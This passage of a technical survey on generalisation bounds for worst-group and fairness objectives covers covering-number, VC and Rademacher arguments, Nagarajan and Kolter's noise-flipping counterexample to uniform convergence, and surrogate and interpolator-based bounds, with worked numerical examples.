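for a fixed constant $C>1$. The inputs of every group must have thin tails and must vary enough in every direction, including among the inputs that activate the neuron. Under these assumptions, closeness to $w_*$ also keeps the loss of every group within a constant factor of OPT, plus a term proportional to $\varepsilon$. If OPT is 0.1 and the factor is 5, the worst group may have a loss of about 0.5. Removing the factor is not an option in this setting, because even with a single group no polynomial-time algorithm can do so.

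Theory for deeper models lags far behind practice. Cao and colleagues report promising results from using their group-weight update in language-model pre-training, but their theorem does not cover that setting. It does not cover overparameterised models either, because the proof also relies on uniform convergence. This requires about $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples from each group, up to logarithmic factors. With $d=100$ parameters and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 10,000 examples per group before constants, a hundred times the number of parameters.

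## Covering-number guarantees for each group

The second step of the guarantee, from training data to new data, needs uniform convergence in every group. The standard proof replaces the infinite class of models with a finite set of representatives, and gives a bound that grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to examples in the group. This bound is often good enough for small models, but for a large network and a small group it is hundreds of times larger than the largest possible error rate.

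### From a finite set of models to the whole class

Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1 and the permitted parameters form a ball of diameter 1 in $d$ dimensions. Suppose also that the loss on every example is $L$-Lipschitz in the parameters, meaning that moving them by a distance $r$ changes the loss by at most $Lr$.

The proof starts by covering the class. We pick points in the ball, called centres, one at a time, each more than $\beta/L$ from all earlier ones, until no more can be added. Every model is then within $\beta/L$ of some centre, and its loss on any example is within $\beta$ of that centre's loss. Balls of diameter $\beta/L$ around the centres do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of diameter $1+\beta/L$. Comparing volumes shows that there are at most $(1+L/\beta)^d$ centres.

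The next step concerns a single centre $c$ and a single group $i$. The centre does not depend on the data, so its average loss over the group's $n_i$ examples is probably close to its true risk. Hoeffding's inequality makes this precise:

$$\Pr\big(|R_i(c)-\hat R_i(c)|>t\big)\le 2e^{-2n_it^2}.$$

The chance that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their chances. Adding up over all centres and all $K$ groups (a union bound), and choosing $t$ so that the total is $\delta$, gives a bound that holds for every centre in every group at once. The last step extends it to all other models. Replacing a model by its nearest centre changes the true risk by at most $\beta$ and the empirical risk by at most $\beta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model and every group therefore satisfy

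$$|R_i(\theta)-\hat R_i(\theta)|\ \le\ 2\beta+\sqrt{\frac{d\ln(1+L/\beta)+\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n_i}}.$$

If $\beta$ is about $1/\sqrt{n_i}$, the bound is of order $\sqrt{d/n_i}$, up to logarithmic factors. The number of groups has little effect because it appears only inside a logarithm, whereas the number of parameters multiplies the logarithm because it is an exponent in the count of centres. The table gives the bound for four groups with $L=10$, $\beta=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$.

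| Models covered | Group of 10,000 | Group of 56 |
|---|---|---|
| One model fixed in advance | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| All models with 10 parameters | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| All models with 100 parameters | 0.21 | 2.5 |
| All models with 25 million parameters | 93 | 1,240 |

ResNet-50, a standard image network, has roughly 25 million parameters, and the Waterbirds training set has 56 images of waterbirds on land. Even without the logarithm, $\sqrt{25{,}000{,}000/56}$ is about 670, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing this square root to 0.1 would take 2.5 billion examples from that group. A coarser cover does not help, because at $\beta=0.5$ the term $2\beta$ is already 1 and the square root, with the logarithm included, is still above 800. The cover would need fewer centres if the parameters had to stay in a much smaller set, which is the idea behind bounds that use the norms of the weights.

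Cousins uses covers for training as well as for the proof. The algorithm in the 2021 malfare paper lists the centres of a cover and returns the one with the lowest empirical malfare. For an error of $\varepsilon$ with $K$ groups, the cover's radius is $\varepsilon/(3\sqrt K)$. The factor $\sqrt K$ is needed because the algorithm measures distance by the root-mean-square difference in loss over all the training data, and a centre can be close to a model by this measure but differ more from it in one group. The statistical argument only requires the logarithm of the number of centres to be moderate, but the algorithm has to evaluate every centre. With 10 parameters and the values used in the table, the logarithm is 69 but the number of centres is about $10^{30}$.

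### Other measures of size

Classification error does not have the Lipschitz property, since a tiny change in the parameters can flip a prediction. Diana and colleagues therefore use the VC dimension $D$, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Their bound for group $i$ is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{D\ln n_i+\ln(1/\delta)}{n_i}}.$$

Even an infinite class of classifiers can produce only finitely many labellings of $n_i$ points. If $n_i$ is larger than $D$, the logarithm of the number of labellings is at most about $D\ln n_i$, which replaces $d\ln(1+L/\beta)$. Linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions have a VC dimension of $d+1$, so the two approaches give similar results for them. The bound also applies to the randomised models that Diana and colleagues' algorithm returns, because the gap of a random mixture is at most the average of its members' gaps.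 It covers every model in the class, so it holds whatever group weights the algorithm used.

If a network can fit any labelling of a group's 56 examples, its VC dimension is at least 56, so the bound is at least $\sqrt{\ln 56}\approx 2$, ignoring constants. This argument does not require counting parameters.

Rademacher averages use the data more directly. Give each example in group $i$ a random sign $\sigma_j$, either $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and find the model whose losses correlate best with the signs. The Rademacher average is the expected value of that correlation:

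$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_i=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_\theta\frac1{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\sigma_j\,\ell(\theta;z_{i,j})\Big].$$

The empirical Rademacher average $\hat{\mathfrak R}_i$ measures how well the class can fit pure noise on group $i$'s inputs. Cousins and colleagues use the standard result that, with high probability, the trained model's gap in group $i$ is at most $2\hat{\mathfrak R}_i+2\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n_i)}$. A cover with $N$ centres shows that the Rademacher average is at most $\beta+\sqrt{2(\ln N)/n_i}$, but the true value can be much lower, for example when the inputs vary in only a few directions. If the class can fit every labelling, though, some model errs exactly on the examples whose random sign is positive, so the average is $\tfrac12$ and the bound is at least 1, which is again uninformative.

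A better algorithm can't avoid this problem in general. Cousins proves that, for classification error with finitely many labels, uniform convergence is equivalent to what the 2021 paper calls fair-PAC learnability. A hypothesis class is fair-PAC learnable if some algorithm, given enough data, gets within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the best malfare in the class, with one sample size for all group distributions and all power means with $p\ge1$. A replacement for uniform convergence must therefore assume something about the distributions or give a weaker guarantee than near-optimal malfare over the whole class.

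### From group gaps to the objective

The Lipschitz property appears a second time when the gaps of the separate groups become a bound on the training objective. For power means with $p\ge1$, the objective's error is never larger than the largest group gap, but Cousins also gives a sharper bound. If $s$ and $\hat s$ are the lists of true and empirical group risks, then

$$|M_p(s;w)-M_p(\hat s;w)|\ \le\ M_p(|s-\hat s|;w).$$

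The right-hand side is the power mean of the gaps. If the gap is 0.02 for a group with 90 per cent of the population and 0.15 for a group with the other 10 per cent, the objective's error is at most about 0.03 at $p=1$, 0.05 at $p=2$, 0.12 at $p=10$ and 0.15 for the maximum. The more an objective protects a small group, the more its guarantee depends on how well the data represent that group.

If each group's gap is of order $\sqrt{d/n_i}$, ERM's average gap, which weights each group by $n_i/n$, is at most of order $\sqrt{Kd/n}$, so its guarantee depends on the size of the whole dataset. Group DRO's guarantee depends on the maximum gap, which is of order $\sqrt{d/n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group. Diana and colleagues make the same observation about their minimax bound. For the Waterbirds data, the bound for the maximum is more than four times as wide as the bound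 for the average, and collecting more images of the common groups would not narrow the bound for the maximum.

Theorem 7.3 in Cousins's paper on robust objectives turns this into a sample size. Suppose that with $m$ examples per group, each group's gap exceeds $\sqrt{v\ln(t/\delta)/m}$ with probability less than $\delta$. Here $v$ summarises the complexity of the class, and $t$ is the number of separate probability statements behind the bound. For any power mean with $p\ge1$, including the worst one over a set of permitted weights, it is enough to have

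$$m\ \ge\ \frac{v}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{tK}{\delta}$$

examples from each group for an error of $\varepsilon$. The covering argument gives a $v$ of order $d$, up to logarithms. With $v=100$, $t=3$, four groups, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is about 55,000 examples per group. The theorem allows only for the trained model's gap. A comparison with the best model in the class also involves that model's gap, so a strict guarantee may need up to four times as many examples.

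The theorem also covers objectives that satisfy a weaker condition, where a change of $\varepsilon$ in the group values can change the objective by a multiple of $\varepsilon^\alpha$ with $\alpha<1$. The factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ then becomes $1/\varepsilon^{2/\alpha}$. Welfare functions that aggregate utilities with $0<p<1$ satisfy only this weaker condition. At $p=\tfrac12$, with two equally weighted groups whose utilities are 0 and 1, raising the lower utility to 0.01 raises the aggregate from 0.25 to 0.30. A small estimation error for the worst-off group can therefore become five times as large in the objective. No power mean with $p\ge1$ can amplify errors in this way, which Cousins considers a reason to minimise malfare rather than maximise welfare.

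### Parameter counts in recent bounds

Fairness papers still use this kind of proof. Wang and Chen (2026), in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*, study models that predict how much each person would benefit from a scarce resource, such as medical care, so that a second step can divide the resource fairly. Their training objective combines the prediction error, the disparity in that error between groups, and the loss in fairness of the final allocation. Assuming bounded parameters and Lipschitz losses, they prove that the trained model's objective exceeds the best possible value by at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/N}$, plus a term that does not involve $d$. The bound has no logarithmic factor because they use chaining, which combines covers at many radii.

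Wang and Chen acknowledge that the bound is vacuous once $d$ exceeds $N$. With 2,000 training instances, $\sqrt{d/N}$ is 0.1 for a linear predictor with 20 parameters and 3.2 for a network with 20,000. $N$ is the number of whole allocation problems, each of which includes people from all groups. The theorem therefore bounds the combined objective and gives no separate guarantee for a small group.

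A similar term appears when nobody has labelled the groups. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) trains against an adversary that may raise the weight of any part of the data that a sufficiently simple function can pick out. With high probability, the excess worst-case risk is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\alpha_0}\sqrt{\frac{\gamma+\ln(1/\delta)+(d+1)\ln(L^2n/\gamma)+\ln n}{2n-1}}.$$

The adversary can multiply the density of the data by at most $1/\alpha_0$, and $\gamma$ limits the complexity of its choice. A simpler adversary thus gives a smaller bound, but the term in $d$ remains. The same paper trains ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, where $d/(2n-1)$ is about 2,600 before the logarithm. The theorem therefore can't explain the worst-group accuracy of about 86 per cent that the method achieved there.

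### Choosing how much data to collect from each group

The bounds so far take the dataset as given. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, showed that if a developer can decide during training which group to sample next, learning for the worst of $K$ distributions takes only about $K(\ln K)/\varepsilon^2$ more examples than learning for one. For classes with VC dimension $D$, *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* later showed that a total of $(D+K)/\varepsilon^2$ examples is enough, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the known lower bound.

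Uniform convergence in every group separately would take about $KD/\varepsilon^2$ examples. With ten groups, $D=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 100,000 examples, compared with 11,000 when training on a changing mixture of the groups. The mixture method needs fewer because it chooses a model using data from all the groups together, so each group needs only enough examples to estimate its own risk.

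However, the bound still depends on the VC dimension $D$. If $D$ is on the order of 25 million, the total is again about 2.5 billion examples for $\varepsilon=0.1$. The result also does not help when the dataset is fixed and no more examples can be drawn from one group.

### How other groups' data narrow the class

The bounds for a fixed dataset treat each group as if the model had been chosen using only that group's examples, but one model has to serve all the groups. If 99 per cent of the training objective comes from other groups, their data alone rule out most models. Cousins and colleagues derive a bound from this observation.

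For group $i$, they hold the other groups' data fixed and ask which models could still turn out to be the minimiser. The answer must not depend on group $i$'s own sample, or the usual Rademacher argument would fail. They therefore first define the set with group $i$'s true risk, which nobody knows, and then construct a slightly larger set from the data that contains the first one with high probability. For a weighted average of the group risks, $F(\theta)=\sum_jw_j\hat R_j(\theta)$, the larger set consists of the models with

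$$F(\theta)\ \le\ \min_{\theta'}F(\theta')+2w_i(\hat\eta_i+\varepsilon_i).$$

Here $\hat\eta_i$ is the ordinary gap bound for group $i$ over the full class, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the much smaller bound for one fixed model. With high probability, the trained model is in this set, and its gap is at most twice the set's Rademacher average plus $2\varepsilon_i$. The permitted slack is proportional to the group's weight. If $\hat\eta_i+\varepsilon_i$ is 0.5, the slack is 0.05 for a group with weight 0.05 and 0.65 for a group with weight 0.65. A group with a small weight has little influence on the objective and can't move the minimiser far, so it can't cause much overfitting.

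They illustrate this with a least-squares problem that has two parameters and three groups. The estimated Rademacher averages, computed on the prediction errors before squaring, are as follows:

| Group size | Full class | Restricted class |
|---|---|---|
| 6,500 | 0.047 | 0.046 |
| 3,000 | 0.075 | 0.046 |
| 500 | 0.183 | 0.135 |

The largest group gains almost nothing, the smallest gains about a quarter, and the middle group gains the most in relative terms, almost two fifths.

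The main simulation uses logistic regression with 15 parameters and three groups that make up 75, 20 and 5 per cent of the data. The groups have similar but not identical true parameters. Over seven runs at each sample size, the shared model almost always had a lower test risk for each of the two smaller groups than a model trained on that group alone. The exception was the smallest group at the largest sample size, where a separate model trained on its about 1,640 examples did better. At that point, compromising with the other groups raised the group's risk more than their data lowered it.

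The new bounds were also tighter than the old ones. When training minimised the average, they matched the old bounds at small sample sizes and improved on them only at larger ones. When training minimised the maximum, they were tighter at every sample size and appeared to shrink faster. The improvement reached a factor of ten, but this was for the largest group, where a tighter bound was least needed. These results come from a setting with far more data than parameters (1,640 examples and 15 parameters).

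### Dependence on curvature

The restriction works only where the objective curves upwards, because there a model with a low objective value must be close to the minimiser. Cousins and colleagues give a one-parameter example in which every label is 0, the model predicts a constant $c$ between $-1$ and $1$, and the loss is $c^2$. If $c^2$ is near its minimum, $c$ must be near 0. With $n=10{,}000$ examples and $\delta=0.1$, the restriction lowers the Rademacher average from about 0.004 to 0.0003, and the average shrinks at a rate of $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

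In least squares with several parameters, the objective is a quadratic function around its minimiser $\hat\theta$. With $A$ for the weighted second-moment matrix of the inputs and $c$ now standing for the slack, the restricted class is

$$(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top A\,(\theta-\hat\theta)\ \le\ c.$$

This is an ellipsoid whose half-axes have length $\sqrt{c/a_k}$, where the $a_k$ are the eigenvalues of $A$. With a slack of $c = 0.04$, the half-axis is 0.2 for an eigenvalue of 1, 2 for an eigenvalue of 0.01, and 20 for an eigenvalue of 0.0001. In the flat directions of an overparameterised model, the eigenvalues are zero, so the ellipsoid extends to infinity. For the maximum, the class is an intersection of ellipsoids and is unbounded in the same directions.

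The theory requires bounded losses, so the parameters need a separate limit. Cousins and colleagues cap the sum of the parameters' absolute values, at 1 in the two-parameter example and at 15 in the simulation. In a flat direction this cap is the only limit, and it would apply even without data from the other groups.

Flat directions leave the training predictions unchanged, so more of the damage to group $i$'s bound comes from directions in which its own inputs vary and those of the other groups do not. Suppose that group $i$'s inputs have second moment $s$ in such a direction. The eigenvalue is then $w_is$, and since the slack is $2w_i(\hat\eta_i+\varepsilon_i)$, the half-axis is

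$$\sqrt{\frac{2w_i(\hat\eta_i+\varepsilon_i)}{w_is}}=\sqrt{\frac{2(\hat\eta_i+\varepsilon_i)}{s}}.$$

The weight cancels, and the other groups' data do not appear. The two-person example from the previous section has such a direction. If group A has ten thousand copies of its example, then in the one-parameter version these keep $\theta$ close to 1, which also determines the prediction for group B. In the three-parameter version they keep only $\theta_1$ close to 1. The prediction for B is $\theta_1+\theta_2$, so $\theta_2$ remains free to fit B's single example. When there are many more parameters than examples, almost any new input contains a component that no earlier input had.

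Neural networks also present a computational obstacle. Cousins and colleagues estimate the Rademacher averages by drawing random signs and maximising a linear function over the restricted class. This is practical because convex losses make that class a convex set. The models with low loss in a large network do not form a convex set, so the same calculation is not guaranteed to find the maximum.

Suppose the calculation could be done for a network that can fit any labelling of the whole training set. For every labelling of group $i$'s examples, some model produces that labelling and makes no errors on the other groups. All of these models satisfy the restriction, because the full-class bound $\hat\eta_i$ is at least 1, so the slack allows any error in group $i$. The restricted class then has the same Rademacher average as the full class, $\tfrac12$, however much data the other groups have.

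## Why tighter uniform-convergence bounds can also fail

A bound over every model that a network can represent is useless partly because it covers many models that training would never choose. The bound can be restricted to models with small weights or, more radically, to the models that the training algorithm produces from typical datasets, but neither restriction always works. In some measurements on neural networks, bounds based on weight norms rise as the training set grows, while the test error falls. In some simple problems, even the smallest class containing the algorithm's usual outputs gives a bound of nearly 1, although every model in that class makes almost no errors. The same can happen within a single group.

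### Norms that grow with the data

Norm-based bounds replace the parameter count with measurements of the trained weights. Two quantities appear in many of them. One is the distance between the trained weights and their random starting values. The other is the product of the layers' spectral norms, where the spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. Leaving out factors for the size of the network and of the inputs, the bounds have roughly the form

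$$\frac{\text{product of spectral norms}\times\text{distance from the start}}{\gamma\sqrt n}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the margin, the amount by which the score of the correct class exceeds the highest other score. If the numerator stayed the same as $n$ grew, the bound would shrink as $1/\sqrt n$.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured these quantities on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They trained a fully connected network of depth 5 and width 1,024 on one example at a time, until it classified 99 per cent of the training images with a margin of at least 10. As the number of training images $n$ grew, the test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$. But the distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, and the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to $n$. As a result,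 two well-known norm-based bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. At these rates, ten times as much data divides the test error by 2.7 and multiplies the bounds by at least 4.8.

The result depends on how the network is trained. With batches of 32 examples, the bounds did fall, as $n^{-0.23}$, but the test error fell faster, as $n^{-0.44}$. With 16,384 training examples, larger batches lowered the bounds by about two orders of magnitude but slightly raised the test error, so the bounds ranked the batch sizes in the wrong order.

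Nagarajan and Kolter also trained networks from the same starting point on independently drawn datasets. The distance between the resulting weights grew with $n$ too, but every network on the straight line between two such solutions had the same test error as the two solutions. A bound over a ball that contains all these solutions grows as they spread out, even though the spread does not reduce accuracy.

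### A likely dataset that the model gets entirely wrong

To find out whether better measurements could solve the problem, Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a problem simple enough to analyse completely. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each input has a signal part $x_1=2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$, and a noise part $x_2$ with $d$ independent Gaussian coordinates of mean 0 and variance $32/d$. The noise is unrelated to the label. A linear classifier predicts the sign of $w_1\cdot x_1+w_2\cdot x_2$. Its weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step of size 1 to raise $y\,(w\cdot x)$ on every example, which gives

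$$w_1=\sum_{j=1}^n y_jx_{1,j}=2nu,\qquad w_2=\sum_{j=1}^n y_jx_{2,j}.$$

For this classifier, the margin of an example is $y\,(w\cdot x)$, which is positive when the prediction is correct. For training example $i$ it is

$$\underbrace{4}_{\text{signal}}\;+\;\underbrace{\|x_{2,i}\|^2}_{\text{own noise, about }32}\;+\;\underbrace{y_i\,x_{2,i}\cdot\sum_{j\ne i}y_jx_{2,j}}_{\text{noise of the other examples}}.$$

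The signal contributes $2nu\cdot 2u=4n\|u\|^2=4$. The example's own noise contributes about 32 because $w_2$ contains a copy of it. The last term averages zero and has a standard deviation of about $32\sqrt{n/d}$, or about 1 if there are 1,000 noise coordinates for every training example. Training examples therefore have margins of about 36. A new example has no copy of its noise in $w_2$, so its margin averages about 4, with a standard deviation of about 1. The model gets about 4 in 100,000 new examples wrong.

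Suppose we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the signal and the label. Each example's own noise now contributes $-32$ to its margin, which becomes about $4-32=-28$, so the model misclassifies the entire flipped dataset. Gaussian noise is symmetric around zero, so this dataset was just as likely to be drawn as the original.

A uniform bound has to cover such pairs of models and datasets. Let $\theta_T$ be the model trained on dataset $T$, and $\hat R_S(\theta_T)$ its error on dataset $S$. The bound may ignore a set of datasets with total probability $\delta$. Let $\mathcal G$ contain the rest. The tightest two-sided bound that still covers the algorithm's usual outputs is then

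$$\varepsilon^*(n,\delta)=\inf_{\mathcal G:\ \Pr(\mathcal G)\ge1-\delta}\ \ \sup_{S,T\in\mathcal G}\big|R(\theta_T)-\hat R_S(\theta_T)\big|.$$

"Two-sided" refers to the absolute value, which counts both overestimates and underestimates of the true risk. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that if $\delta<\tfrac14$ and $d$ is large enough, the test error is at most $\varepsilon$ with high probability, but $\varepsilon^*\ge1-\varepsilon$.

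The proof shows that no choice of $\mathcal G$ can exclude all the flipped datasets. A random dataset $S$ falls outside $\mathcal G$ with probability at most $\delta$. The flipped version $S'$ has the same distribution, so it also falls outside with probability at most $\delta$. The model trained on $S$ has true risk above $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$, and it classifies some example in $S'$ correctly with probability at most $\delta$. If $4\delta<1$, there is at least one dataset $S$ for which none of these four events occurs. For that dataset, the model's true risk is at most $\varepsilon$ and its error on $S'$ is 1.

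In this example, a standard norm-based bound is the length of $w$ (about $6\sqrt n$) times the typical length of an input (about 5.7), divided by the margin (36) and by $\sqrt n$. Ignoring constants, this is about 0.94 for every $n$. According to the theorem, no other description of the typical weights would make a two-sided uniform bound useful.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a two-layer ReLU network of width 100,000, trained to separate points on two spheres of radii 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell as $n^{-0.5}$. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and reversed its label, which again produced a dataset as likely as the original. The network misclassified every point in the new dataset, even when it had been trained on 65,536 points.

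### Flipping the noise in one group

The same argument applies to each group. Let $\varepsilon_i^*$ be $\varepsilon^*$ with the risks replaced by those of group $i$. Suppose the group sizes are fixed and every group's data follow the linear construction. If we flip the noise only in group $i$, the new dataset is as likely as the original. The model trained on the original dataset still fits the other groups but misclassifies every flipped example in group $i$. The four-event proof then gives $\varepsilon_i^*\ge1-\varepsilon$, although the group's true risk is at most $\varepsilon$.

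A bound on the average can be small while the bound for one group is useless. Suppose inputs from group $i$ have a noise part and inputs from the other groups contain only the signal. Every trained model then classifies the other groups perfectly, on any dataset. The gap in the average risk cannot exceed group $i$'s share of the data, which is 1.2 per cent for a group of 56 among 4,795 examples. The tightest bound is therefore at most 0.012 for the average and nearly 1 for the worst group.

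Giving the group more weight makes the problem worse. Let $a$ be the ratio of the group's training weight to its share of the data, so that $a=1$ in ERM. If all groups have the same signal, the signal contributes 4 to the margin whatever the weights, while each example's own noise contributes $32a$. If four groups have equal weights, a group of 56 among 4,795 has $a\approx21$, and its flipped examples have a margin of about $4-685=-681$. The flipped examples are classified correctly only when $a<\tfrac18$, but group DRO tends to raise the weights of small groups on which the model does badly. The extra weight also adds noise to predictions on new data, so $d$ must be larger to keep the test error equally low.

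The bound can also be close to 1 for a group on which the model does perform badly. Two groups of 56 among the 4,795 examples illustrate this. In the aligned group, the signal agrees with the label, as it does in the examples outside both groups. In the misled group, the signal has the opposite sign, much as the background in Waterbirds points to the wrong label for waterbirds on land. With ordinary ERM and 1,000 noise coordinates per example, the two groups compare as follows.

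| | Aligned group | Misled group |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on training examples | 35.9 | 28.1 |
| Training error | 0 | 0 |
| Typical margin on new examples | 3.9 | −3.9 |
| Margin on flipped examples | −28.1 | −35.9 |
| True error | 0.00006 | 0.99994 |
| Tightest two-sided bound | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |

The model fits the misled group by memorising its noise, which doesn't help with new members. A developer who has only the training errors and the bounds can't tell the two groups apart, even though the model works almost perfectly for one and fails almost completely for the other.

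### The direction of the error

The two groups have large bounds for opposite reasons. In the aligned group, the model's error on some likely dataset is far above its true risk, while in the misled group, its training error is far below its true risk. Only the second gap matters for safety, because to guarantee that a model is good, it is enough to show that bad models are unlikely to do well on the training data. Bartlett and Long (2020) make this objection to Nagarajan and Kolter's result in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*.

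The group guarantee in the first section also requires only an upper limit on $R_i(\hat\theta)-\hat R_i(\hat\theta)$ for the trained model. In the aligned group, this difference is at most $\varepsilon$ for every typical model and dataset, because an empirical error can't be negative. In the misled group, it is nearly 1 on the training data. A tight one-sided bound would therefore separate the two groups.

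Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem does not apply to one-sided bounds. They reply that existing techniques, including the standard ways of turning PAC-Bayes bounds into statements about a single network, bound the absolute difference, and that making these techniques one-sided is not trivial. It would also be circular to restrict the class to models with low true risk and then point out that their one-sided gaps are small, since the bound was supposed to establish that low risk.

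The theorem also covers only particular distributions and training without an explicit penalty on the weights. Nagarajan and Kolter leave open whether uniform convergence works with a penalty such as weight decay. In the experiment with spheres, the argument no longer applies when the outer sphere has radius 2, because the network then classifies the altered dataset perfectly. The result is therefore a counterexample to a general method of proof, and whether it applies to a given network has to be tested empirically.

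### Bounding a simpler model first

One reply keeps uniform convergence but applies it to a different model. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, compare the trained model $\hat\theta$ with a surrogate $Q$, a model that behaves similarly but depends less on the details of the training data. The expected generalisation gap then splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb E\big[R(\hat\theta)-\hat R(\hat\theta)\big]=\mathbb E\big[R(\hat\theta)-R(Q)\big]+\mathbb E\big[R(Q)-\hat R(Q)\big]+\mathbb E\big[\hat R(Q)-\hat R(\hat\theta)\big].$$

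Uniform convergence only has to control the middle part. The surrogate may fit the training data less well, which adds to the last part. The first part needs a separate argument.

Linear regression with more parameters than examples illustrates this. Negrea and colleagues consider the minimum-norm solution, the perfect fit with the smallest weights, when the labels contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$. They prove that no class containing this solution with probability above two thirds can have a two-sided uniform gap that settles at or below $1.5\sigma^2$. The actual gap can be close to $\sigma^2$, because the training error is zero and the noise in new labels is unavoidable. Their surrogate is the minimum-norm solution for the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. Under suitable conditions on the input covariance, uniform convergence holds for these surrogates, and the trained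 model's expected risk approaches $\sigma^2$. Nobody can compute the surrogate in practice, since the noise is unknown, but the proof doesn't require computing it.

Another of their examples is a classifier for strings of bits that errs only on inputs formed by reversing every bit of a training input. Its true error is negligible, but reversing every bit and every label in the training set produces an equally likely dataset on which it misclassifies every example. The surrogate ignores the first $k$ bits of each training input and averages over all the values they could have had. With 1,000 training examples of 100 bits each, ignoring 20 bits brings their bound on the expected gap down to about 0.014.

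A surrogate can also give different bounds for the aligned and misled groups in the table. Setting $w_2$ to zero leaves a classifier that uses only the signal. With fixed group sizes, this classifier is the same for every training set, so the bound for one model fixed in advance applies to it. For a group of 56, that bound is about 0.21. The surrogate makes no training errors in the aligned group, so the full model's true error there is at most about 0.21 plus the tiny difference between the full model and the surrogate. In the misled group, the surrogate gets every training example wrong, so the bound stays at 1.

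Nagarajan and Kolter had considered setting $w_2$ to zero, but objected that a bound for the modified classifier does not explain why the original one works. The decomposition meets this objection by bounding the difference between the two models separately. However, the calculation relies on knowing which coordinates are noise. Negrea and colleagues' theorems also concern the risk on a single population, whereas a guarantee for every group requires $R_i(\hat\theta)-R_i(Q)$ to be small in each group, not just on average.

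### Covering only the perfect fits

The flipped dataset is a problem because the bound compares a model with data that the model does not fit. Restricting the class to models with zero error on the dataset actually drawn removes this comparison. Every remaining model has zero empirical risk, so the gap equals its true risk, and one-sided and two-sided bounds are equivalent.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, use this idea for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the inputs and $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)$ its trace, which equals the average squared length of an input. With high probability, every perfect fit whose weights have length at most $B$ satisfies

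$$R(\theta)\ \le\ (1+\gamma)\,\frac{B^2\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)}{n},$$

where $\gamma$ is now a correction that tends to zero as $n$ grows. $B$ must be at least the length of the true weights $\theta^*$. If the variance of the inputs is spread over many more directions than there are examples, the minimum-norm solution has length at most about $\|\theta^*\|+\sigma\sqrt{n/\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)}$. Using this value for $B$ gives a bound of about

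$$\Big(\sigma+\|\theta^*\|\sqrt{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)/n}\Big)^2.$$

When $\sigma=1$, $\|\theta^*\|=1$ and $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)=100$, 10,000 examples give a norm of about 11 and a bound of about 1.21. A million examples give a norm of about 101 and a bound of about 1.02, close to the unavoidable noise of 1. The bound can therefore be good even as the norm grows. But the constant in front has to be exact, because a bound twice as large would approach 2, and we could learn little from it about how well the model predicts.

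This result applies to Gaussian data and squared loss, although Koehler and colleagues see no reason why similar bounds couldn't hold much more widely. *Optimistic Rates* (2021) extends it to models that do not fit the data perfectly, with a bound that depends on each model's norm and training error.

We can apply the bound to each group separately, but it is loose for small groups. A model that fits all the data also fits group $i$'s $n_i$ examples, so the theorem holds for that group alone if its inputs are Gaussian. The denominator then becomes $n_i$, while $B$ must still be large enough to fit the noise in all $n$ labels. If the groups have the same covariance and noise level, the bound for group $i$ approaches $\sigma^2n/n_i$. For a group of 56 among 4,795 examples, that is about 86 times the noise level, even if all groups follow the same distribution and the true risk in each is close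 to $\sigma^2$. A useful group version would have to account for how the other groups' data limit the weights.

### Bounds computed from the trained model

Many bounds depend only on the trained model and the sample size, not on the distribution. Bartlett and Long show that such bounds can fail even if they are one-sided and do not come from uniform convergence. They consider bounds on the excess risk of the minimum-norm solution, which is its risk minus the lowest possible risk. The bound must be valid for a broad set of distributions and must not get much worse when the amount of data increases slightly. For some simple distributions, every such bound stays above a positive constant with probability at least one half for most sample sizes, although the true excess risk falls as $1/\sqrt n$.

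The proof compares a continuous input distribution, where new inputs never repeat the training inputs, with a finite pool of points, much of which the training sample covers. If there are as many draws as points in the pool, about 37 per cent of the points appear exactly once in training, and the model reproduces the single noisy label it was trained on for each of them. When such a point comes up again with a new noisy label, the expected squared error is twice the noise variance, so the excess risk doesn't vanish. Bartlett and Long choose the label distributions so that the trained models look statistically the same in both cases. A bound that depends only on the model and the sample size must therefore be large enough for the finite pool, which makes it too large for the continuous distribution.

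Koehler and colleagues explain why this does not contradict their theorem. The bounds Bartlett and Long rule out use neither the training error nor the noise level, whereas a bound restricted to perfect fits uses the fact that the training error is zero. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) concludes more broadly that if an overparameterised algorithm learns well enough on some distributions, no bound can be tight for it on all distributions. A bound for a specific algorithm and distribution can still be tight.

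In response, recent work puts more information about training into the bound. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) keeps uniform convergence but computes the leading term from the path the parameters follow during training. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) replaces global constants with quantities measured along the training path.

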